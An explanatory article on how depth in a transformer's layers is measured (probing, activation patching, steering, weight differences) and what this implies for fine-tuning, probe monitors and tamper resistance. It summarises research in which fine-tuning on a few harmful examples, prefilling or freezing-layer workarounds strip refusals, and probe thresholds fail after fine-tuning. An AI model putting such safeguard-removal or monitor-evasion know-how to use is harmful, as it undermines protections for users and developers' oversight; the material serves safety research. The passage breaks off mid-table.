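# Layer depth in language models and what it implies for fine-tuning, monitoring and tamper resistance

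## Layers, fine-tuning and three meanings of depth

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Almost all current models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers, often a few dozen, before predicting the next token. Researchers have tried to find out which layers handle facts, passages memorised from the training data, the refusal of harmful requests, and the persona that a chatbot presents. The answers matter to anyone who retrains a model, monitors it, or publishes its weights (the learned numbers that make up the network), because they must decide which layers to work on.

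### From prompt to next token

The model first turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. That vector is the start of the token's residual stream, the running vector that every layer takes as input and adds to. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, giving each token a weighted mix of what the stream holds at that token and the ones before it. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small network with one hidden stage, then processes each position separately. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) writes layer ℓ as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

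$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer ℓ. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. It picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. For a prompt like "The capital of France is", attention has to bring information about France to the last position, MLPs supply much of the associated knowledge, and the final layers have to turn this information into a high score for "Paris".

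Substituting each layer's equation into the next gives a plain sum:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right)$$

The final vector is the initial one plus what each of the L layers added, so whatever layer 8 adds is still there at layer 20 unless a layer in between cancels it. The layer that puts information into the stream (storage) can therefore be far from the layer that turns it into output (read-out), and a claim that a behaviour "sits at layer 12" could refer to either. The layers are less independent than the sum suggests, because each term depends on all the earlier ones. A change at layer 3 alters what every later layer computes.

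Models have different numbers of layers, so comparisons between them use relative depth, which is a layer's number, counted from the input, divided by the total. Layer 16 is halfway through Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, but a third of the way through Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48.

### Changing the weights and reading the activations

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. In full fine-tuning every weight can change, and training pushes the weights toward values that make the answers in the new data more probable. The result is a second model as large as the first. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021), is much cheaper. It leaves a weight matrix $W_0$ of size d × k as it is and trains a small addition:

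$$W = W_0 + BA$$

B has size d × r and A has size r × k, where the rank r is far smaller than d or k. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file for one adaptation from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Adding BA into $W_0$ after training lets the model run as fast as before.

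With either method, whoever runs the training can train only some layers and freeze the rest. One baseline in the LoRA comparisons already did this, training only the last two layers of GPT-2.

A monitor can use a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while running, as well as its text. The usual tool is a linear probe, a classifier that takes the residual stream h at one chosen layer and computes a score, w·h + b. A developer fits w and b on labelled examples, such as activations from harmful and harmless prompts, and sets a threshold above which the monitor raises an alarm. The vector w is a direction in activation space along which the property varies. Many properties vary along such a direction, though *Understanding AI from the Inside* also lists a fair number of counterexamples. The standard measure of a probe is its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example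 above a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

A high AUROC shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, trained probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts in six chat models, then fine-tuned each model on 100 harmful examples. The fine-tuned models refused almost nothing, but the unchanged probes still reached AUROCs between 0.750 and 0.995. Probes on three base models, which had never had safety training, separated the same prompts nearly as well as probes on their safety-trained descendants (0.907 to 0.944, against 0.946 to 0.976). So the probes had mostly found a distinction that comes from pretraining and can remain after refusal disappears. The alarm thresholds, however, sorted at most 60% of prompts correctly in 49 of 72 measurements, because fine-tuning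 had shifted all the scores together.

### Who does the fine-tuning

A company that serves a model from its own computers can put filters around it, run a probe on every request and withdraw a bad version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. OpenAI rolled back a GPT-4o update in April 2025 after outside testers found that it encouraged self-harm. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because the weights are public and people download the model more than three million times a month.

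Once a model's weights are public, users can run it on their own hardware with their own software, so they can leave out any probe shipped with it. They can also retrain the model. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any safeguard, and that a developer can at best make this onerous. "Tamper resistance" therefore means how much effort it takes to make a safeguard fail by changing a released model's weights or activations. Current models have little of it. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models, including five with added defences. For every model, they found an attack that made it highly compliant with harmful requests while largely preserving its general ability.

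A defence can still be worth having, depending on whom it has to stop. In the mildest case, nobody is trying to get past the defence. A developer fine-tunes a model for an innocent purpose and accidentally weakens its safeguards. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports this in Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo after training on ordinary instruction datasets, though harmful data did more damage. The developer may also overlook a few harmful examples in a dataset.

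A customer of a fine-tuning service may well be trying to remove a model's safeguards, but has less control than someone who holds the weights. The customer uploads data, while the provider runs the training, keeps the weights, and can screen the data, freeze layers or test the result. Screening the data is weak protection on its own. Qi and colleagues removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards through OpenAI's service with ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, and did so again with ten examples that contained nothing overtly toxic. OpenAI is now closing the service. According to a notice quoted in the developer-forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, existing customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027.

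The adaptive attacker has the weights, knows the defence and adjusts to it by choosing the data, the length of training and the layers to train. Hossain and colleagues point out that defences that act during or after fine-tuning require the defender to control the fine-tuning. Against this attacker, then, only protections the developer built into the weights before release can help.

Whether freezing layers preserves a model's refusals can depend on how much of the fine-tuning data is harmful. Lee and colleagues froze the first 18 layers of Llama-3.1-8B and fine-tuned the rest on mixed data. When 5% of the examples were harmful, the model still refused 74 to 92% of harmful requests. When 15% were harmful, it refused 8 to 14%. This defence might help a provider worried about accidental contamination, but an attacker can defeat it by using the higher percentage.

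### Three things that "deep" can mean

Writers on safety training use "deep" and "shallow" in several senses, which causes a good deal of confusion. *Layer depth* is where in the stack of layers the model computes something. *Token depth* is how many tokens into a reply the model's safety training still has an effect. *Durability* is how much further training, in examples or steps, it takes to undo a behaviour.

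*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) made token depth prominent. The researchers compared the token-by-token predictions of a safety-trained model and its base model on 330 harmful instructions paired with harmful answers. The predictions differed strongly over the first few tokens of the answer and much less after that. Safety training had mainly changed how the models began their answers. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its replies to the harmful instructions. When the researchers started the base model's replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. When they instead supplied the first tokens of a harmful answer, a technique called prefilling, the safety-trained models completed it more than half the time.

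Their explanation is that training gives a model almost no practice at recovering. People do not write examples in which a reply starts harmfully and then becomes a refusal, and a model that always opens with a refusal never produces a harmful opening for reinforcement learning to correct. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, found the same fading in Llama-3.1-8B and blame the training signal itself, which they argue is stronger for early tokens than for late ones. They cut the success rate of prefilling from 47.5% to 0.2% by penalising the tokens that the base model prefers at every position. This is good evidence that the later positions matter, but it does little to establish why training neglects them.

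A probe's location has two separate coordinates, layer and token position. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), whose title uses "depth" to mean token position, reports that when the special tokens that mark the start of an assistant's turn are inserted partway through a reply, signs of harmfulness are far clearer at those tokens than at the words of the reply.

The 2024 work on token depth best illustrates that safety training can become much deeper in one sense and only somewhat deeper in another. Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat extra training on replies that start out harmful and then break off into a refusal. This deepened the safety training over tokens, and the success rate of a five-token prefill fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. Durability against harmful fine-tuning improved less. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the model gave harmful answers to 55.2% of the test instructions,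 compared with 88.9% for the original model after the same treatment. The gain was proportionally larger for innocent fine-tuning. After training on a dialogue-summarising dataset, the harmful rate was 2.1%, compared with 23.4% for the original model.

Durability can also rise with no change in token depth. In another experiment, the same researchers altered the fine-tuning procedure to resist changes to the first five tokens of a reply, and fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples produced a harmful rate of only 4.6%. A fine-tuning service could impose this procedure on customers, but someone who has downloaded the weights would train the ordinary way and avoid the protection.

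Layer depth is also distinct from durability. Lee and colleagues restored refusal in a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B by copying the original model's activations at a layer near the middle of the stack (activation patching), which gives refusal a fairly definite layer depth. Freezing every layer up to that point did not make refusal durable. An attack that used 100 harmful examples and changed only the layers above reduced the refusal rate from 92–96% to 0–1%.

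### Three predictions

People who locate a behaviour in the stack usually hope to use the location for something, and the hopes come down to three predictions.

Behaviours computed in late layers may be easier to remove by fine-tuning than those computed early, but this depends on how fine-tuning removes them. Few layers follow the late ones, so a change there affects the output almost directly and disturbs little else. An early computation feeds every layer above it, so removing it would presumably damage other abilities. But fine-tuning only has to change the output, and because layers add to a shared stream, a late layer can cancel or ignore what an early one contributed. If fine-tuning works this way, a behaviour stored early is no harder to remove than its late-layer read-out. A fair test would apply the same fine-tuning to behaviours of different layer depth and count the examples needed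 to remove each.

The layer where intervening changes a behaviour most may not be the best layer for detecting it, even though one would expect the signal to be strongest there. The residual stream carries information onward, and a linear probe may separate it more easily at later layers. A probe can also pick up something that merely accompanies the behaviour, as it did in the models that had stopped refusing. Comparing probe accuracy with the effect of intervening at each layer would settle whether the same layer is best for both.

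Lee and colleagues trace a family of defences to the idea of "protecting the place that was found", which assumes that protecting a layer protects the behaviour found there. If refusal depends on certain weights, an attacker who cannot change them should not be able to remove refusal. This inference fails if training can produce the same output in another way, and the Llama result suggests that it can, at least with 100 harmful examples. Smaller attacks are a different case, and the comparison there needs a matched control in which the defender freezes the same number of layers elsewhere. Freezing any large part of a model leaves an attacker fewer weights to train, which might be enough to weaken the attack.

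## How to measure the depth of a behaviour

Testing these predictions requires measuring a behaviour's depth. Some methods only read the activations, some change them, and others examine the weights or retrain the model. Papers usually number layers from 0, so layer 27 of a 28-layer model is its last.

### Probing: where a classifier can decode a property

A researcher trains a probe, which is a simple classifier, to predict a property from one layer's activations, then tests it on new prompts. Repeating this at every layer gives a curve of accuracy or AUROC by layer. In the notation of *Probing Classifiers* (2021), the probe g predicts a label z from $f_l(x)$, the activation of model f at layer l for the input x. The curve shows only at which layers a simple classifier could read the property.

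The layer where probe accuracy peaks is not necessarily where the model computes or uses the property, although people often read it that way. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models encoded linguistic properties that the task did not require, and probes recovered some properties well above chance even when the training data contained them only as random noise.

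A probe can also score well by picking up on vocabulary alone. Lee and colleagues found that word statistics almost perfectly separate two popular sets of harmful and harmless prompts (a score of 0.992). They therefore took both kinds of prompt from a single dataset, where word statistics still reached an AUROC of 0.834 to 0.846. A probe on those prompts has to score above that range, rather than just above chance (0.5).

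Sometimes a probe's accuracy varies too little across layers to single one out. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe on Chameleon-7B, a model that handles images and text, was informative from layer 0 to layer 15, while intervening along the same axis had its largest effect at layer 5. The layers where accuracy rises can be more useful than the layer where it peaks. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict an athlete's sport and chose the layers where accuracy rose rapidly, reasoning that those layers were adding the information.

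### Patching: where a state is enough to restore a behaviour

Activation patching tests whether an activation causes a behaviour. The researcher picks two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" (clean) and "The Colosseum is in" (corrupted). They run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations, then run it on the corrupted prompt and overwrite one activation with the saved copy. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", that activation was enough to restore the clean behaviour.

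Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a variant that corrupts the prompt by adding random noise to the subject's token vectors. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, give an example in which the model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 after "The Space Needle is in the city of", and 0.001 once noise hides the subject. They score a patch at layer ℓ by the fraction of the loss it recovers:

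$$R(\ell) = \frac{M_{\text{patched}}(\ell) - M_{\text{corrupt}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

M can be any measure of the behaviour. Hase and colleagues use the probability of the right answer, and *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) uses accuracy. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the behaviour. In the Space Needle example, a patch that raised the probability to 0.46 would score about 0.5.

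*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that an activation copied from a clean run has already received clean input from every earlier layer. A patch at layer 12 therefore includes whatever layers 0 to 11 contributed to it, and a high score there may reflect computation in those layers rather than in layer 12 itself.

A successful patch also doesn't show that the model depends on the patched state. Researchers test for dependence by copying the state in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, and checking whether the behaviour breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with two components, A and B. If the behaviour requires both, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring A alone doesn't bring it back because B is still corrupted. If either is enough, restoring A brings the behaviour back, but corrupting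 A alone doesn't break it because B still works. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) similarly argues that a successful patch identifies one way to control a behaviour, and there may be others.

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) describes a test that tries to break refusal. The test copies the model's internal state from a run on a harmless prompt into a run on a harmful one, then measures how much the logit difference changes. The logit difference is the gap between the model's raw scores for the most likely refusal token and the most likely compliance token.

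Patching can also fail to locate a behaviour. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) reports that patching single layers of LLaMA-2 13B had an average effect of about zero at every depth. The computation may be spread over many layers, or it may be in a place that these patches missed, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

### How the set-up changes a patching result

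Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how much patching results depend on the experimenter's choices. They ran GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual prompts, corrupting the prompts either with random noise or by swapping the subject for a similar one. They then restored the MLP outputs of five adjacent layers at the subject's last token. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise but barely peaked with swapped subjects. When they varied the number of adjacent layers restored, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped subjects.

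They think noise disrupts more than the fact in question because it produces activations unlike any that occurred in training. They have some evidence for this from GPT-2 small, on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right one of two names. Certain attention heads copy the name, and on clean prompts they put 0.58 of their attention on the correct one. Swapping the names preserved this pattern with the roles exchanged, whereas adding noise split the attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, swapping gave a more concentrated result than noise.

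The choice of metric can also change the result. When Zhang and Nanda swapped subjects, the total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times the effect at its middle tokens measured by probability, but only 1.22 times measured by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for logit difference, so the metric changed which position looked more important. Probability can also miss components that work against the right answer, because if the corruption has already lowered that answer's probability to 0.03, it has little room to fall further.

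Restoring several layers together also tends to produce a sharper peak. In one comparison, the joint effect peaked at 1.40 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects. Such a peak reflects the whole group of layers, so it does not show that the behaviour sits at the middle layer.

Zhang and Nanda recommend using swapped prompts, measuring the effect by logit difference, and patching single layers before groups of layers. They tested models of up to six billion parameters and copied activations only from clean runs into corrupted ones. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a patch that only damages the model can look like recovery when measured by logit difference, because it lowers the model's confidence in the wrong answer.

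### Removing or adding a direction

A narrower intervention changes the residual stream along one direction only. To find the direction, researchers commonly average the activations at a layer over examples that have the property, subtract the average over examples that lack it, and scale the result to length 1. With this vector v, they can remove the direction from an activation h or add a chosen amount α of it:

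$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v \qquad\qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

Ablation removes the direction to test whether the behaviour depends on it, while steering adds the direction to test whether it is enough to produce the behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* measures dependence as the share of performance, $M$, lost after ablation: $1 - M_{\text{ablated}}/M_{\text{intact}}$.

Ablation can show whether a model uses a direction that a probe has found. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing a probe's direction at layer 20 changed the model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements. The researchers also broke the activations down into 16,384 learned features. Removing the 16 that best matched the probe's direction changed behaviour on 6.8% of statements, while removing 16 that matched it and also strongly influenced the output changed behaviour on 12.1%. Removing random features changed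 behaviour on 0.7%. The model therefore used the probe's direction, but removing it left behaviour unchanged on most statements.

Steering depends on what later layers do with the change, so the layer where it works best may not be the layer where the model stores the property. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering a single layer shifted the activations there, but the effect faded within a few layers and never reached the output. Steering a range of layers did change the output. A failed intervention at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer is irrelevant. Ablation can also understate a component's role, because other components may partly make up for the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the other components made up for about 70% of the loss.

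### Weight differences and gradients: where training changed the model

None of these procedures shows what a round of training altered. For that, researchers subtract the old weights from the new ones, matrix by matrix, and compute the size of each difference:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}}, \qquad \|\Delta W\|_F = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i,j} \Delta W_{ij}^2}$$

Adding up the squared sizes of the changes in each layer shows how the total change is distributed across the layers. Lee and colleagues summarise this distribution as the depth below which 75% of the total lies. The gradient of the training loss with respect to a layer's weights gives similar information in advance, because it shows how strongly the next training step would change those weights.

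Attribution patching has a similar name but uses gradients differently. It multiplies the difference between a clean and a corrupted activation by the gradient of the output score with respect to that activation. Guo and colleagues use it as a fast approximation to patching, so it serves the same purpose as patching and does not show where training changed the weights.

A layer whose weights change a lot during training does not necessarily control the behaviour. Training may have altered the style of the answers at that layer and removed the refusals through a small change elsewhere. When Lee and colleagues increased the number of harmful training examples from 50 to 100, the 75% depth moved towards the output on all four models they profiled, but the depth at which patching restored refusal changed, on average, by no more than the spacing between the layers they measured.

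### Training with some layers frozen

To test whether training has to change particular layers, a researcher trains two copies of the model, one with those layers frozen and one with the same number of other layers frozen as a matched control. The researcher then compares how the two resulting models behave.

If training succeeds with the layers frozen, it did not need to change them. The frozen layers can still matter, because they process every prompt and the trained layers build on their output. If training fails, it may also fail in the matched control, as Lee and colleagues found with Yi-1.5-9B. After training on ten harmful examples with the first 40 of its 48 layers frozen, the model still refused 85 to 93% of harmful requests. With the last 40 frozen instead, it refused 80 to 87%, so the result showed almost nothing about the effect of the frozen layers' position. Guo and colleagues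 apply the same control to editing. They compare several choices of components, including a random one, and give each the same number of trainable weights.

Any such result holds only for the training that produced it. More examples or more steps may succeed where a short run failed.

### Why the methods can disagree

Different procedures can give different depths for the same behaviour and all be correct, because each measures something different. In an invented model with 32 layers, layer 9 detects a harmful request, layers 14 to 16 determine that the model will refuse, and the last few layers turn this into the words "I cannot". A probe for harmfulness could work from layer 9 onward and peak at layer 20, where harmful and harmless requests happen to be easiest to separate. Patching would restore refusal from layer 16. Removing the refusal direction might work at layer 16 or at the last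 layer, because the direction has to persist until the model produces its output. Fine-tuning might have changed layers 22 to 28 most, yet could still have worked with those layers frozen.

Measurements on real models diverge in this way. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, compared probing and steering for emotion in three models that handle text, sound and images:

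| Model | Layers | Best layer for probing | Best layer for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 |

The headline figure, a 26-fold advantage for steering at the better depth, overstates the effect because it compares steering at four layers with steering at one. Comparing one layer with one layer reduces the advantage to about sevenfold, and the confidence interval for the stronger effect just includes zero. The two curves are also moderately correlated across layers (0.36 to 0.55), which fails the researchers' preset criterion for a separation. The gap between the peaks meets their other criterion in all three models.

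In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the last layer that added to the refusal direction was deeper than the depth found by patching in two models and shallower in two others. Hase and colleagues found a similar mismatch for facts, where causal tracing barely predicts which layer is best to edit.

### Patching a damaged model, step by step

Patching between two prompts locates whatever differs between them. To study what fine-tuning has done, researchers patch between two models, the original (clean) one and the fine-tuned (damaged) one. Lee and colleagues do this as follows:

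1. Give both models the same harmful prompt.
2. At one chosen layer, overwrite the damaged model's residual stream with the clean model's, at every position in the prompt.
3. Let the damaged model's remaining layers run and pick the next token.
4. Append that token to both models' text, overwrite the same layer at the new position, and continue until the reply ends.
5. Record whether the reply is a refusal, then repeat for other prompts and other layers.

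Both models must process the same tokens, because if the clean model wrote its own refusal, its activations would reflect a different text. The patch replaces the entire stream at that layer, so patching is equivalent to running a hybrid model with clean layers up to the patch and damaged layers above it.

The floor is the damaged model's refusal rate without a patch. The ceiling is its refusal rate after patching the clean state into the last layer, which leaves no damaged layers above it. The *transition depth* is the shallowest measured layer at which patching raises the refusal rate at least halfway from the floor to the ceiling. Lee and colleagues usually use half the ceiling as the threshold, which is almost the same when the floor is near zero. When they rescale their results, they set the floor to 0 and the ceiling to 1.

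In an example with invented numbers, a 32-layer model has a ceiling of 0.96. Patching gives a refusal rate of 0.02 at layer 6, 0.05 at layer 12, 0.61 at layer 15 and 0.93 at layer 18.

| Threshold | Refusal rate required | First measured layer to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the ceiling | 0.24 | 15 |
| Half the ceiling | 0.48 | 15 |
| Three quarters of the ceiling | 0.72 | 18 |

The transition depth is layer 15, a relative depth of 0.47. Lowering the threshold from a half to a quarter gives the same layer, while raising it to three quarters gives layer 18, or 0.56. The spacing of the measurements matters just as much. This example has no patching results for layers 13 and 14, so refusal could have crossed the halfway mark at 13, 14 or 15. Lee and colleagues' main sweep covered eight layers per model, three to five layers apart. Some of their repeated runs agree exactly, partly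 because of this coarse spacing. Their result for Llama-3.1-8B after an unrestricted attack was the same at all three thresholds.

A transition at layer 15 shows that the damaged layers above it can still produce a refusal when they receive a clean state. It does not show that layer 15 computes refusal, or that fine-tuning left the upper layers unharmed. The transition layer is also specific to the pair of models being compared. In all six of Lee and colleagues' models, the transition was deeper after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples than after fine-tuning on the smallest number that removed refusal.

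A sudden jump in the curve does not prove a sudden change inside the model either. Each reply counts as a refusal or not, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that such all-or-nothing measures can attribute the whole effect to whichever contribution crosses the threshold. Also measuring the logit difference at the start of the reply would show whether the model had been moving towards refusal in earlier layers.

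### Controls

The simplest control is a self-patch, which overwrites a model's activation with an identical copy. If the output changes, the code is faulty. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* warns that two pieces of code acting on the same layer can silently produce invalid numbers.

A patch from an unrelated prompt tests whether the content of the clean state matters. Lee and colleagues ran this control on Llama-3.1-8B:

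| Source of the clean state | Refusal, patched at layer 18 | Refusal, patched at layer 27 |
|---|---|---|
| The same prompt | 0.90–0.95 | 0.93–0.95 |
| Another harmful prompt | 0.47–0.55 | 0.90–0.95 |
| A harmless prompt | 0.00–0.07 | 0.00 |

Patching in the state from a harmless prompt restores almost no refusals, so inserting a state from another prompt does not cause refusal by itself. At layer 18, recovery depends partly on the particular request. By layer 27, the state from any harmful prompt works about equally well, which suggests that patches this late mostly transfer a general decision to refuse.

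Controls with random directions and matched layers test whether any disturbance of the same size would have had the same effect. When Wang and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-Omni-7B towards joy at layer 27, the measured probability of joy rose by 0.021, compared with 0.019 for a random direction of equal strength.

Experiments also need to be repeated with several seeds, which set the random choices in each run. In Lee and colleagues' main experiments, a new seed changes the training examples, the test prompts, the initial LoRA weights and the order of training. The choice of seed matters a great deal near the transition. Patching Llama at layer 14 from the same prompt restored refusal to between 0.15 and 0.75 across three seeds, so a single run could have put the transition on either side of that layer.

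Finally, researchers have to check that the patched model still writes sensible text. Lee and colleagues count a reply as a refusal only if it matches a list of refusal phrases and is reasonably predictable under the original model. A model stuck repeating "I cannot" would pass both tests, so they also measure how much the reply repeats itself. This stricter check flagged 1,273 of 28,417 apparent refusals, most of them from a single steering control. The test set should also include harmless requests. Adding a refusal direction to a damaged Qwen2.5-14B restored its refusal rate on harmful requests to 98%, but the model then also refused 66% of harmless ones.

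## Which layers ordinary fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's later layers more than its earlier ones. Researchers first noticed this around 2020 in BERT, an older model that fills in masked words. Because of this pattern, developers freeze the lower layers, add LoRA only near the output, or give later layers a higher learning rate (which scales each training step). Billa (2026) tested how general the pattern is in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, using 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models with 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Thirteen were transformers, and the other two, Mamba and RWKV, process text without attention.

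### Measuring the change at each depth

Billa ran 290 short inputs through each model before and after fine-tuning and recorded the activations at seven relative depths, from 0.10 to 1.00. Averaging over tokens gives one vector per input, so each depth has a cloud of 290 points before fine-tuning and another after it. The Procrustes distance measures how far the shape of the cloud has changed. It centres both clouds, scales them to the same size, rotates one to fit the other as closely as possible, and takes the mismatch that remains:

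$$\Delta_P = \min_{R}\,\|X - YR\|_F$$

X and Y are the two clouds and R is the rotation. A distance of 0 means the clouds match exactly after rotation, and √2 (about 1.41) means they are essentially unrelated. Billa then fitted a straight line to the seven distances. A positive slope means change tends to increase towards the output. For BERT-base trained further on masked words, for instance, the distance rose from 0.066 at the shallowest depth to 0.330 at the last layer, and the fitted slope was 0.265.

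The slope was positive in 189 of 190 ordinary training runs and almost flat (−0.03) in the other. It also varied little with model size. For next-token prediction, it stayed between 0.18 and 0.22 in OPT models from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, though Billa trained the models above 1.3 billion only with LoRA.

The count of 189 slightly overstates the evidence, because some of the runs used settings that favour late change. Billa froze the bottom half of the model in 38 runs, and in another 38 the learning rate fell by 5% per layer towards the input. But the slope was also positive in every run that trained all the weights at a single learning rate, so those settings don't explain the pattern. A more basic problem is that changing the weights in early layers also shifts the activations of later ones, so some upward slope is unsurprising.

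A positive slope also doesn't mean that the last layer changed most. In one Pythia-160m run with a slope of 0.418, the distance was 0.13 at the shallowest depth, 1.18 at depth 0.40 and 0.57 at the last layer. How concentrated the change is depends mainly on the architecture. Billa also used CKA (centred kernel alignment), which compares the pattern of similarities among the inputs before and after fine-tuning. By that measure, the last layer accounted for 98 to 100% of the total change in GPT-2 and OPT, but 47% in Pythia and 41% in BERT-base. The slope was generally steeper when the fine-tuning objective was further from the pretraining objective.

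### Do later layers just receive larger updates?

Training computes the error at the output and passes a gradient back through the layers, so the later layers may simply receive larger updates. In that case the profile would reflect the mechanics of training and say little about how the model organises its computation. To test this, Billa rescaled every layer's update after each training step so that

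$$\frac{\|\Delta W_\ell\|}{\|W_\ell\|} = 0.001$$

This equal-step control moves each layer by 0.1% of the size of its own weights, in the same direction that training moved it. If larger updates to the later layers fully explained the slope, the slope should disappear.

Billa applied the control to five small transformers of two designs. In a sequential design, the MLP reads the residual stream after attention has added to it. In a parallel design, both read the same stream and the layer adds both results to it. Two of the training objectives involve predicting missing or upcoming text. The other two, SimCSE and Barlow Twins, which Billa calls contrastive, train the model to give matching vectors to two versions of the same sentence. The table gives the slope under ordinary training, then under the control.

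| Model | Design | Single tokens | Spans of text | SimCSE | Barlow Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Sequential | 0.27 → 0.24 | 0.23 → 0.24 | 0.55 → 0.67 | 0.64 → 0.67 |
| OPT-125m | Sequential | 0.21 → 0.30 | 0.19 → 0.39 | 0.33 → −0.23 | 0.30 → 0.35 |
| GPT-2 medium | Sequential | 0.51 → 0.61 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.85 → −0.01 | 0.65 → 0.38 |
| Pythia-160m | Parallel | 0.13 → 0.00 | 0.18 → 0.02 | 0.42 → −0.11 | 0.28 → −0.24 |
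| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | 0.27 → 0.16 | 0.31 → 0.16 | 0.40 → −0.15 | 0.28 → −0.16 |

The sequential models kept a positive slope in 10 of 12 cases, and both exceptions were with SimCSE. Among the parallel models, CodeGen kept more than half its slope when predicting text, while Pythia lost nearly all of it. Both models' slopes became negative on the contrastive objectives. Larger updates to later layers therefore explain much of the pattern in some models and little of it in others.

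The collapses are hard to interpret, however. Pythia's slope for next-token prediction is zero, but the distance rises from 0.37 at the shallowest depth to 0.96 at depth 0.40, then falls to 0.48 at the last layer. The early layers of these decoders receive almost no gradient on the contrastive objectives. The control scales that gradient up to the required size, so Billa thinks the early layers mostly receive noise. If so, the control itself helps to produce the collapse.

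The control also made the models move further. Billa chose the value 0.001 to keep the total change comparable with ordinary training, but Pythia's average distance over the seven depths was 0.71 with the control and 0.14 without it. For OPT-125m, the averages were 0.18 and 0.07. When OPT trained on SimCSE under the control, the distance was between 1.12 and 1.19 at six of the seven depths, so close to the ceiling that little slope was possible.

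The contrast between the designs did not hold in larger models. Under the control, the next-token slope fell from 0.296 in OPT-125m to 0.099 in OPT-1.3B, and rose from zero in Pythia-160m to 0.265 in Pythia-1.4B. Billa describes the gap as narrowing, and it did shrink, from about 0.30 to 0.17, but it also reversed direction. Each larger model was run only once, so it would be unwise to predict a model's profile from its layer design.

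### Instruction tuning, safety tuning and reinforcement learning

All of Billa's runs used Wikipedia text, and none involved instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of four OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the largest model, the CKA similarity between the two versions stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 at the end. They suggest that the training signal weakens as it travels back from the output, but they did not run an equivalent of the equal-step control.

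Safety tuning might be different. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, trained copies of Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and concludes that learning to refuse harmful requests disturbs earlier layers more than the other tasks do. The evidence is thin. It consists of three unusual directions of change at layer 7 after safety tuning, compared with one after each other task. Chopra's broader measure compares the features that a sparse autoencoder (a tool for splitting activations into many separate features) finds before and after training. There, safety tuning looks almost identical to training on arithmetic problems:

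| Task | Feature similarity, layer 7 | Feature similarity, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.898 | 0.707 |
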